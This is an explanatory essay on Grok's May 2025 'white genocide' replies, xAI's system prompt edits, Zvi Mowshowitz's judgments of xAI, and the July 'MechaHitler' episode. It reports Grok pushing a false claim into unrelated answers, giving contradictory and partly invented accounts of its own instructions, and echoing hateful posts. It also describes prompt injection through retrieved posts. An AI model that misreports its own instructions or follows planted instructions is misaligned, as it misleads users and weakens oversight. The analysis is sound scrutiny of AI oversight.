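# Zvi Mowshowitz on Grok's "white genocide" replies and xAI's system prompt, May 2025

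## What Grok did on 14 May 2025, and the evidence about the cause

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. People can use it in a private chat or by tagging the @grok account on the social network X, which xAI owned by the spring of 2025. When tagged, the Grok reply bot answers in public, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. Many people on X regularly tagged it to settle arguments. For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, the reply bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball, television and dogs.

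Most of the argument about the cause concerns Grok's system prompt, which is text that the operator writes and the model receives before the user's message. It sets the tone, length and rules of the answer. The same prompt accompanies every question, so anyone who edits it changes all the answers at once, and can change them back just as fast. Fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the model itself, takes longer and leaves no trace in the prompt.

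Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, covered the episode in a post called "Regarding South Africa" and in later posts, and drew conclusions from it about how AI companies work. The strength of those conclusions depends on which parts of the story have better evidence than a screenshot.

The claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a campaign of racial extermination is false. In February 2025 a judge of the Western Cape High Court, Allie (2025), in *Gerntholtz and Others v Pieterse N.O and Others*, called such a genocide "clearly imagined and not real". A man convinced that the genocide was coming had left much of his estate to the Boerelegioen, a group that the judge found to be white supremacist, and his siblings contested the bequest. The judge weighed no crime figures, so the ruling is a slightly weaker finding of fact than the BBC's headline,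 *Claims of white genocide 'not real', South African court rules*, suggests. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, cited crime data that also count against the claim. South African police data suggest that farm attacks hit all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive, and a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, found white South Africans underrepresented among murder victims.

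The subject was in the American news that week. On Monday 12 May a government-chartered flight brought 59 Afrikaners, white South Africans of mainly Dutch descent, to Dulles airport outside Washington as refugees. Michigan Public's *First Afrikaners arrive in U.S. under radically redrawn refugee program* (2025) noted that the wider US refugee programme remained largely on hold. President Trump justified the exception by citing the "genocide that's taking place", as Lee, Santana and Magome (2025) reported the next day in *Trump says administration welcomed 59 white South Africans as refugees*.

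### What the replies said

One user asked Grok how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then started a new paragraph about South Africa. It said that some people cite farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer" as proof of genocide, that courts and experts attribute the attacks to ordinary crime, and that it remained "skeptical of both narratives". The song dates from the struggle against apartheid, and "Boer" refers to a white farmer. Another user asked Grok to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer. In its answer, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes from Wired, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and cited murder rates reported by an Afrikaner lobby group. When a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a number and then digressed.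 According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, the digression ended with "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses".

In these replies, Grok kept raising the claim of "white genocide" but hedged or leaned against it. If someone had succeeded in making Grok endorse the claim, it would have asserted it, so the replies look more like a fixation on the topic than a change in Grok's position. In a reply about enterprise software that TechCentral reproduced, Grok compared switching systems to trading a Lego castle for wooden blocks. A few sentences later, it wrote that "Courts and analysts deny 'white genocide'", though it said some groups insist on it.

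However, hedging is not neutral when the claim is false. When Nolan and Smith's magazine, Fortune, asked Grok about the claim on Thursday, the bot called it "widely debunked" and said that no credible evidence supported it. "Highly debated" is clearly more favorable to the claim than that answer. But Thursday's answer came after xAI had started fixing the problem and may itself reflect a correction, so answers from the week before would be a better baseline.

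There is no serious doubt that the replies happened. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document them, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC reporters then got the same behaviour from several X accounts, as reported in NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also tried it by posting a photograph from the Westminster dog show with the question "is this true?", and the answer began with white genocide. Quartz found that xAI had removed nearly all of the replies by Thursday morning, so anyone counting how many endorsed the claim and how many doubted it has to work from what users and reporters saved.

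### Grok's accounts of its own instructions

A few of the replies seemed to explain the behavior. In a thread about a congressional hearing, a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok answered with an equivocal paragraph on Kennedy. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reports that Grok then added, without having been asked about its instructions, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real".

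Later that Wednesday Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted a screenshot in which Grok offered the "verbatim" text from its system prompt. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reprinted it, as did other outlets. The supposed instruction was to "accept the narrative" of a white genocide as true and to regard farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. Grok was to acknowledge that the issue is complex but make sure its responses reflected this view "even if the query is unrelated", a phrase that appears in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site.

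That last phrase would explain the baseball reply, but a language model would also be likely to generate it if a user pressed for an explanation. A chatbot's self-report, meaning what it says about its own instructions or workings, comes from the same process as the rest of its text, and that process produces plausible sentences whether or not they are true. The model sometimes copies its prompt faithfully and sometimes makes one up, and the two look alike to a reader who sees only the output.

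Another problem with Grok's self-reports was that at least part of what looked like inside knowledge came from the public's own guesses. The reply bot uses retrieval, in which software fetches posts and web pages and gives them to the model as material for an answer. By Wednesday afternoon, many people on X were saying that somebody had tampered with Grok. When CNBC asked, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?", Grok answered that it "appears I was instructed" to, citing users' posts and press coverage of the episode. It named Musk's influence as the likely source, based on his public statements.

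Grok's explanations also varied by day and by who was asking. On Thursday morning it flatly denied to CNBC that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. It gave Fortune a long apology that blamed an explicit directive from "my creators at xAI". Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports a technical explanation from Grok, in which a fine-tuning update in May had given too much weight to a cluster of topics and there was no rogue instruction. Quartz recorded a version with a "temporary bug" and no command from xAI or Musk. After xAI published its own account, Grok said that "some rogue employee" had changed the prompt without permission.

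These cannot all be right, and one contains a checkable error. In its apology to Fortune, Grok said a 2025 High Court ruling had found that farm attacks are part of broader crime trends. Judge Allie's judgment does use the word "imagined", but it contains no finding about crime trends.

Still, the text in Tufekci's screenshot should not be dismissed, because it closely matches the reply about Kennedy. Both have the bot accepting the genocide as real and the song as racially motivated. Quartz quotes a fragment of another reply with the same formula. Several users got this formula, at least one of them without asking for it. A real instruction would produce that pattern, but so could retrieval, if the bot was reading its own earlier posts. The surviving screenshots do not establish which posts came first. The prompt probably contained something similar, but nobody outside xAI knows the wording.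 Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* argued that only people at the company could confirm it.

### What xAI said, and what it left out

xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, then posted a statement on X late on Thursday 15 May. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed it in full. xAI wrote that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies and core values, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes.

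Three promises followed:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to catch bad answers that automated systems miss.

The first promise took effect at once. That same Thursday, an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) quoted a line from the new GitHub page: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The quote does not show whether the page continued to match what the bot actually received.

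xAI's statement is the best available evidence about the mechanism. Only xAI could look at the logs, and it went against its own interest by conceding that someone could rewrite a public bot's instructions before dawn with nobody checking. The statement establishes that the prompt changed and that the change concerned a political topic. But xAI did not quote the change or mention South Africa, so readers cannot tell whether Tufekci's screenshot was accurate, close or invented. Publishing the offending lines would have taken the company a few seconds, and it was putting the rest of that day's prompt on GitHub anyway.

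xAI also did not say who made the change. News reports spoke of an employee, and xAI's promise about employees' changes implies one, but its description of the change did not mention one. The company announced no consequences for anyone. It did not explain how the person got around the review, when it noticed the change, or when it restored the old prompt. If xAI's time of 3:15 a.m. is right, the change was live for hours before users noticed it on Wednesday afternoon, and perhaps for hours before the company did.

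On 15 May, Grok also answered a question about the Holocaust by casting doubt on the figure of six million Jewish dead, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources that might have political motives. The Decoder suggested that this could be a side effect of the same tampering, and noted that xAI had not said whether the two were connected. But the ordinary prompt, which xAI published, already told Grok to distrust mainstream authority, and a model applying that rule without judgment could have produced the same answer without any tampering.

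### The February precedent

Three months earlier, xAI had given a very similar explanation. In February 2025, days after the release of the Grok 3 model, users discovered an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Euronews (2025) described an archived conversation in which a user asked Grok for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and for the instructions behind its answer. Grok's reply included the instruction but still named Musk as "a notable contender".

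Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change within days. Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, collected posts in which he wrote that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that the company reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes a post in which he called the change "obviously not in line with our values". In May, xAI again said that a prompt change had violated its values.

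In February, Grok's self-report about its prompt turned out to be right, since a named executive confirmed the instruction. That makes Tufekci's text somewhat more credible than it would be alone. The February case also makes it harder to accept a lone offender as the full explanation for May. One person had been able to change what a public chatbot told users about the company's owner without asking a colleague. In May, xAI said that somebody had gone around its review process. Either the company introduced that process between the two incidents and it failed at an early test, or it already existed in February and had now failed twice. In both cases the problem is at least as much who could edit the prompt as who did. Babuschkin took a more favorable view in February, saying the system was "working as it should" because the prompt was open to users and they had caught the problem.

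### Inference from outside

Before xAI commented, people who know software had largely guessed the cause. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the outbursts looked to him like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". He hoped he was wrong, because it would be very bad if the people who control widely used AIs edited the AIs' opinions on the fly.

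Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made the more careful argument to 404 Media. He said a subtle change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would have shown up only in answers to relevant questions. Grok was bringing up South Africa in unrelated answers too, which is what happens when someone adds a block of text before every message. Changing the weights also takes time, he said, and this change looked hasty. Golbeck noted that chatbot answers normally vary from one attempt to the next, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended.

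By itself, her argument shows only that the replies had a common source, not that the source was the prompt. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt but did not rule out other causes. Fine-tuning could have led to overfitting, where a model applies a newly learned pattern far too widely. Or xAI could have amplified a concept inside the model, as Anthropic, a rival company, did on purpose in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic found the internal features of its model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them until the model brought up the bridge everywhere.

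The form of the replies counts against that last idea. In Anthropic's demonstration, the obsession changed the answer itself. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model proposed driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Grok usually answered the question about HBO or baseball normally and then added a separate passage about "white genocide", which looks much more like a model following two sets of instructions in turn. xAI later said the prompt was the cause, and nothing in the surviving replies contradicts that.

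The motive is less clear. UnHerd passed on one almost innocent theory. In it, a developer saw a growing number of questions about white genocide and wrote an instruction for handling them, which Grok then wrongly applied to unrelated questions. That would explain the hedged tone of Grok's replies, but it fits less well with xAI's account that somebody bypassed review to make a change that violated the company's core values. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a bad experiment as possible explanations and could not choose between them.

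The case that Musk ordered or inspired the change is circumstantial. He grew up in South Africa, had accused some of its politicians of "actively promoting white genocide", and ran the company, and Grok began raising the subject in the week the refugees arrived. On the Thursday, just after the replies were deleted, he posted that South Africa would not license his satellite internet service because he is not black. The February instruction had also happened to protect him. However, Grok had often contradicted Musk in public, including on immigration, and as the owner he probably would not have needed to bypass his own company's review to change the prompt. An employee could also have made the change to please him, without being ordered to. No document or witness has linked him to the edit, and he had not commented on who made the edit when Platformer published its article on the night of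 xAI's statement.

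## What Mowshowitz concluded about xAI and other AI companies

Nobody outside xAI can say who edited the prompt, so a judgment of the company can't depend on who did it. In February, when xAI first blamed an employee for a prompt change, Mowshowitz based his judgment on the fact that one employee could make such a change at all. His views below come from other posts, written before and after "Regarding South Africa".

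### An employee who could act alone

Mowshowitz (2025) began *Grok Grok* as a review of the new Grok 3 model, which he found better than he had expected and useful for anything involving posts on X. Then, over a weekend, the instruction shielding Musk and Trump became public, and he devoted half the post to it. He gave xAI "serious props" for admitting the change and reverting it quickly, and some credit for not trying very hard to hide the prompt. He noted that the company could have denied everything.

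Mowshowitz did not accept Babuschkin's excuse that the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He thought the employee had absorbed it. His main argument was that even if Babuschkin was right, xAI would still have hired someone who did not understand how the company worked and let that person push a new prompt to the public alone. That failure of control would be worse than the bad line itself, because the next unsupervised edit could be about anything.

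He also borrowed a test from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. If users had found an instruction in OpenAI's prompt not to criticize Joe Biden or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would anyone have accepted that a former Google employee had added it alone? Mowshowitz asked his readers whether their answer was different for xAI, and whether it should be. This is a good check on favoritism, but it can't show that xAI's story was false, because a story from either company could sound like a cover-up and still be true.

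The argument about control applies almost unchanged to the May incident, and it doesn't require guessing at the motive. xAI said that someone had got around its review. A rule that someone has to break is better than no rule, as a defender could fairly say, but this one didn't stop the edit from going live on a bot that was answering the public.

*Grok Grok* describes an earlier prompt edit, which nobody called unauthorized. Between 20 and 21 February, xAI added a line to block an embarrassing question then circulating online. Mowshowitz called it a band-aid because slightly rewording the question got past it. He thought xAI could move Grok's politics within a reasonable range by changing how it trained the model, but that this would take real work. xAI seems to have edited the prompt instead when Grok embarrassed it. The May edit, made at 3:15 a.m. and about a single political topic, looks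 like the same habit, although this does not prove that the same people or reasons were behind it.

Mowshowitz made his clearest remark about testing in July, after the reply bot had praised Hitler. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz (2025) found a line that xAI had recently added to the prompt fairly innocuous in intent, but wrote that the company really should try such changes out first. The advice fits May better than July. Many of the July examples came from users who were trying to provoke the bot, and a tester asking ordinary questions might have missed the problem. In May, the fault appeared in replies to questions about baseball and television, so someone who tried the new prompt on a few dozen everyday posts would probably have seen it quickly.

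### Musk's possible part

In February Mowshowitz offered two explanations that involved Musk but didn't require him to have written the line. One was "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent", meaning that employees do what they think the boss wants without being asked. The other was that Musk or another leader had demanded an immediate fix when there wasn't time for a decent one. Mowshowitz called the second explanation the default assumption, based on Musk's management style. That is a reasonable prior, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the line.

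There is slightly more evidence for May. Tufekci (2025), in *The day Grok lost its mind over 'white genocide'*, a reprint of her New York Times article, describes an exchange on X on Tuesday 13 May. Musk shared a video of a procession of crosses, whose caption said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Another user asked Grok about the video, and Grok largely debunked the claim of genocide, citing statistics. xAI says the prompt was changed at 3:15 the next morning.

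In *AI #117*, his weekly roundup of 22 May, Mowshowitz credited Tufekci with identifying a plausible trigger for the change that day. That judgment seems right. The exchange explains the timing better than Monday's refugee flight does, because it put Musk, Grok and the farm murders in one thread within a day of the edit. It also resembles what happened in February, when Grok produced an awkward reply about Musk and an instruction on that subject followed.

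However, Grok often contradicted Musk. Platformer mentions transgender issues as well as immigration, and most of those contradictions led to no known edit. If contradicting Musk were enough to trigger an edit, there should have been many more edits. The exchange also doesn't show who was responsible. Musk might have complained to someone, an employee might have seen the thread and decided to help, or somebody might have believed the caption.

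Of these, the eager employee best fits xAI's claim that the change was unauthorized. It would also be the hardest to fix by disciplining one person, since a replacement would have the same boss and the same reasons to please him. Tighter review would help only if the reviewers were willing to reject edits they thought Musk would like.

### The comparison with GPT-4o

Tufekci's article also made a comparison with OpenAI. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI itself had approved the update, and later said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

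Mowshowitz's comment in *AI #117* is only a few lines long. He called GPT-4o "an absurd sycophant" and described Tufekci's comparison as a general warning about what AI companies might choose to do with their bots. He added drily that this is apparently what makes some people worry about the "safety" of bots (the quotation marks are his). He seems to have found this a strange reason to start worrying, and the same issue has a regular section on people who fear that AI will kill everyone.

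Mowshowitz was scornful of both xAI's and OpenAI's results, but he did not compare the companies' conduct in that item, and the two cases differ in ways that matter for his argument about control. xAI said that one person had evaded its review process, while OpenAI followed its process and approved a bad model. Requiring a second person to approve every prompt change might have stopped the South Africa edit, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the people who approved that model were the ones who made the mistake. Publishing GPT-4o's system prompt would not have revealed much either, because the flattery came mainly from training.

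The OpenAI and xAI cases show that a company, or someone inside it, can change a chatbot's answers to a very large number of people from one day to the next. Neither is a clear example of a company deliberately and secretly steering its users. OpenAI chose to train on users' approval but did not set out to build a model that flattered them, and xAI denied having chosen the May change. Users noticed both changes because the results were ridiculous. A careful edit that only tilted answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

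Musk had bragged about making Grok 3 less "woke", and Mowshowitz recalls in *Grok Grok* that before he tried the model, he feared Musk would bias its answers and he would not know when to trust them. He was relieved at first, because Grok criticized Musk freely. The instruction about Musk and Trump ended that relief, and he wrote that xAI had lost a lot of trust and would find it extremely difficult to win back.

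How much the damage matters depends partly on who reads Grok's answers. In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz said he found it harder and harder to believe that anyone used Grok, "the ultimate two-handed language model", presumably a dig at its habit of answering on the one hand and on the other. By July he noted that people on X often cite it as an authority. In May he may have been thinking of the private chat, where he would compare Grok with other companies' models. The reply bot's answers appear under other people's posts, where they are seen by readers who never chose to use Grok.

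### Why Grok's own explanation is weak evidence

*No, Grok, No* reminds readers that they cannot rely on what an AI model says about itself, because models "don't know the information in the first place". DeepLearning.AI's article on the May episode had likewise called Grok "not a reliable reporter".

This is a sound rule of thumb, but it is slightly too strong for system prompts. A model has no record of the meetings where people decided how to train it, or of who edited a file. But it does receive the system prompt as text, and Grok had quoted its prompt correctly in February.

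So Mowshowitz's warning applies more to some of Grok's May statements than to others. Grok's statements to Fortune that its "creators at xAI" had directed it, and to CNBC suggesting that Musk was behind the change, deserve almost no weight because a prompt would not normally contain that information. The supposed wording in Tufekci's screenshot deserves more weight because a prompt could have contained it, though Grok's description of it as "verbatim" is not further evidence.

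Mowshowitz did not strictly follow his own rule. Earlier in the July post, he took up Grok's report that it had based a partisan answer on a handful of sources, and from there he raised the question of who controls the sources. He qualified this with "if so", which is a sensible way to treat a self-report, as a lead that someone then has to check against other evidence.

Mowshowitz also warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the bot was responding to. Someone could use them to make it look as if an ordinary question had produced an outrageous answer. He added that the examples in posts like his are obviously cherry-picked and somewhat engineered, and that this is the standard way to look for failures.

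Hidden text cannot explain the whole May episode, since reporters reproduced the replies and xAI admitted the edit. It is a greater concern for single images, including the one showing the supposed instruction. Nothing suggests that Tufekci's exchange contained hidden text, but the image alone could not rule it out.

### A quirk, then a pattern

Looking back in July, Mowshowitz treated the May episode as fairly minor. *No, Grok, No* calls it "one particular absurd quirk" and mentions it alongside February's narrow instruction not to criticize particular people. By then he was worried instead about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". He summed up the sequence with "Three (escalating) times is enemy action", a play on a line from Ian Fleming's *Goldfinger*, in which the villain attributes the first encounter to chance, the second to coincidence and the third to an enemy.

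Mowshowitz accuses xAI of doing it on purpose only in the joke, and only if it is read literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued that the July replies served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. Mowshowitz wrote that Musk would have prevented them if he had known, though he thought what Musk did want was probably rather vile. Without the accusation, the joke's point is that three failures are too many to blame on bad luck.

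PolitiFact listed the same three episodes that week and asked why this kept happening, so critics of the company were not alone in grouping them. The episodes did not all work the same way, since xAI traced the first two to individual prompt edits, whereas in July it had announced a general upgrade of the bot. The sequence is therefore poor evidence of a single motive and even poorer evidence of a single culprit. It is much better evidence of weak checks before release, because each time xAI released a change to the public and users found the problem.

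Mowshowitz described an "extremely clear pattern" of deeply irresponsible failures, and said people should consider that record when deciding whether to trust xAI and Grok, and for what purposes. He thought it was useful to have the record before xAI's systems could do far more harm. He was also unsure whether Grok would write secure code, since training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. By xAI's account, however, the May change was to the prompt and not to the model, so that worry doesn't follow from the incident.

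A defender of xAI could point out that the replies stopped within hours, and that the company admitted the change a day later and went beyond an apology by publishing its prompts. Grok also makes its mistakes in public. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted in July, called it in some ways "the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet". A simple count of scandals is unfair to xAI, because a chatbot that answers only in private could fail just as often without anyone listing its failures.

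Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He had praised the February admission, and in July he called it excellent that the failure had happened in the open. But a quick reversal shows only that xAI could act once people complained. The May admission was also less informative than the one in February, which came from a named executive and explained the edit. Judging by those two statements, xAI had become less forthcoming about individual edits by the time it promised more openness about its prompts.

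## Whether publishing the prompts worked

xAI started posting Grok's prompts on GitHub as part of its apology, and some people who doubted the apology still thought every AI company should do the same. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, from a group of forecasters who worry about superintelligent AI, argues for this at length. Because a prompt is so much quicker to change than a model, the group argued, the most flagrant abuses so far have gone through the prompt, and if the prompt were public, everyone could see them.

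The group found the South Africa replies comical and worried more about edits that nobody would notice. A later Grok might gently steer people toward favorable opinions of Musk, or a chatbot might recommend a particular antidepressant to a user who said they were sad. The group also feared that a few people could eventually use far more capable systems to take control of the economy. It wanted outsiders to be able to read and object to instructions such as "always obey the chief executive."

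Because a company could still manipulate its model through training, the group asked companies to publish both the prompt and the "model spec", a written statement of the values a company wants its model to learn. OpenAI and Anthropic had already more or less published their specs. The group urged other companies to follow and governments to consider requiring publication, since a rule in any large market would in practice bind companies everywhere. It allowed exceptions, so a company could, for example, black out a list of dangerous bomb-making techniques if it explained the gap and outside experts vouched for the hidden text.

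In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta wanted companies to publish their prompts with a version history, so that readers could follow the edits. She also wanted them to disclose when they had adjusted a model by hand because of the news or an executive's decision, and to keep audit trails of the model's outputs. She didn't think a company could strip the values out of a chatbot, but she thought it shouldn't hide them. xAI announced its plan to publish Grok's prompts just before her piece came out. She wrote that it might be a positive step, or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

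### What the repository leaves out

The prompt repository, the GitHub page with Grok's prompts, covers only one of the things that shape a reply. Suppose someone tags @grok under a baseball video. The model already has habits from its original training and from fine-tuning, and the repository shows neither. Software then combines the system prompt with the user's question and the surrounding thread, and may add retrieved posts or web pages. The model writes its answer from all of this.

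Even the system prompt varies between users. xAI posts it as a template, with some lines that apply only when a feature such as web search or memory is switched on. In December 2024, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison noted that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location (*14 posts tagged “grok”*, an archive page from his blog). Readers of the repository therefore can't see the finished prompt behind a particular reply.

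Retrieved posts can also contain instructions. In February 2025 Willison described a trick by Fabian Stelzer, who had put a made-up keyword in a post on X along with a disguised request for a haiku. When someone later used the keyword in a question, Grok replied with the haiku, so Stelzer had altered its behavior without changing xAI's prompt.

Grok's answers may also change for reasons that the published prompts don't show. In April 2025, tests by The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment to the model's output. The posts and articles that Grok retrieved could also have changed, so the tests don't prove that xAI did anything. When someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

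In *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report carried by NZCity, Andrew Berry of the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the published prompts but said they revealed only a small part of how Grok works. He suggested that companies also describe how they filter training data and which sources they give extra weight. Those details would tell readers more about lasting bias than the prompt does, but they would not have helped anyone catch the 3:15 a.m. edit to the prompt.

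### Whether the posted text is the text in use

Outsiders can't see what xAI's servers send to the model, so they can't confirm that it matches the file on GitHub. They can ask Grok to recite its prompt and compare its answer with the file, but a bot with web search might find the published version and repeat that.

Willison raised this possibility in July 2025 about Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's next model that cost $300 a month. A user reported that it refused to show its prompt. Willison found this notable because Babuschkin had written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. Another user's screenshot then suggested that the refusal might be a display bug, and showed what looked like the prompt. Willison added that Grok might have searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, and concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell for sure.

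The AI Futures Project expected ordinary corporate law to deal with fake prompts. It argued that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that whistleblower laws would encourage employees to expose a secret prompt. This argument is fairly convincing for a company that posts a forged prompt, but much less so for one that forgets to update the file, because leaving an old prompt online is not clearly a lie.

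### A stranger's edit

GitHub lets outsiders propose changes through a "pull request", which the owner can accept or reject. Within days of xAI's promise, a user called ExistentialEnso proposed telling Grok to "always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true". Other users encouraged xAI to adopt the change, and an xAI engineer accepted it, according to the report on NZCity. xAI reversed the change before it could take effect on X.

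ExistentialEnso said this showed that xAI still had no guardrails, and that a rogue employee would have an even easier time. That goes a little too far, because the text never reached the live bot. But xAI had just promised that nobody would change the prompt without review, and an engineer then approved a stranger's version of the instruction that had caused the scandal. For a while, the repository also contained an instruction that the bot on X was not using. In July, the bot was using an instruction that the repository did not contain.

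### What happened in July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved @Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that weekend xAI added lines to its published prompt telling Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

On 8 July a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler". xAI began removing the posts and took the bot offline for a time. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

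Mowshowitz considered several possible causes in *No, Grok, No*. Before the Hitler posts, when Grok was giving partisan answers about the Democrats, a user called Grace said the public prompts hadn't changed and that she suspected retrieval. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the weekend edit that Czopek describes, unless she looked before xAI posted it or missed it. Mowshowitz also quotes another user, Wyatt Walls, who had noticed a large edit that removed warnings about relying on X posts and search results. Grace's claim is weak evidence about what caused the Hitler posts, because they came after the published prompt had changed.

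Mowshowitz did not believe that the one line another user blamed could have caused Grok's behavior. He was very confident that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have behaved this way with the same line in their prompts. He thought removing the warnings could explain some of the behavior, but not all of it. Unless someone had a better idea, his "baseline presumption" was that fine-tuning was the cause and the prompt changes contributed.

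He also described how a modest push could make a model's statements more and more extreme. If a company makes the model accept what people on X hint at and state the implications openly, the model will then continue in the manner of someone who would write such things, which makes its next answer worse.

The comparison with other chatbots is good evidence that something besides that line made Grok unusually prone to going wrong, but it doesn't show that xAI had recently fine-tuned the model. Mowshowitz noted that only the public bot seemed to have gone wrong, while the private Grok was reportedly fine. If both used the same model, the difference would have to come from the prompt, the retrieved posts or some other part of the set-up. But xAI may have been running different versions, so fine-tuning remains possible.

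xAI gave its own explanation on 12 July through the @grok account. It said it had run "ablations", experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each one does, and had traced the problem to three instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in the reply.
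- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. This is consistent with Musk's remark about compliance. It would also explain why the private Grok was unaffected, since two of the three instructions are about replying to posts.

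xAI had an interest in this answer, though, because a company can delete three lines much more easily than it can retrain a model. In a comment that Willison called astute, Ian Bicking said it was credulous to blame a prompt update when other models couldn't be pushed into Nazism that way. Willison's post adds that even if the prompt did unlock the behavior, xAI must have been much looser about safety than its competitors for that to be possible.

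Willison then searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. By xAI's account, that line had been running on X and helped cause Grok's worst public failure, yet it was missing from the repository despite the company's promise in May. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. That would keep xAI from forgetting an update, but readers would still have to trust its software to copy the whole text.

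Three days later xAI did post its changes for Grok 4, which it had released on 9 July. When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) recorded the fixes on 15 July. In one line, xAI told Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them.

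In this case, xAI published the wording of the edits and its reasons for them. But it also said that the model had arrived at Musk's opinions by reasoning from the fact that xAI had made it. If so, someone reading the earlier prompt would probably not have predicted that behavior.

### What a reader would have learned

If the repository had existed on 14 May and xAI's software had updated it automatically, a reader puzzled by the baseball reply that afternoon could have found a new line about South Africa in its history, added at about 3:15 a.m. Someone might have raised the alarm hours earlier. The line's wording would have shown whether Tufekci's screenshot was accurate, though the reader still wouldn't have known the motive for the change.

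With the manual system xAI actually used, the same reader would probably have found nothing. A person who had just evaded review had no reason to post the edit publicly. The published prompt would still have been the old one, and the reader might have concluded that fine-tuning was the cause. The AI Futures Project mentioned another possibility, that someone had inserted the instruction through a peripheral tool. In that case, even an accurate copy of the prompt would have been misleading.

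In July, readers could see from the published edits that xAI wanted Grok to trust the media less and be more willing to offend. On 10 July Willison guessed that those lines were the root of the problem, but two days later xAI blamed different ones. If xAI's account is right, the repository gave him a fair idea of the company's intentions but led him to blame the wrong instructions.

### The position in 2026

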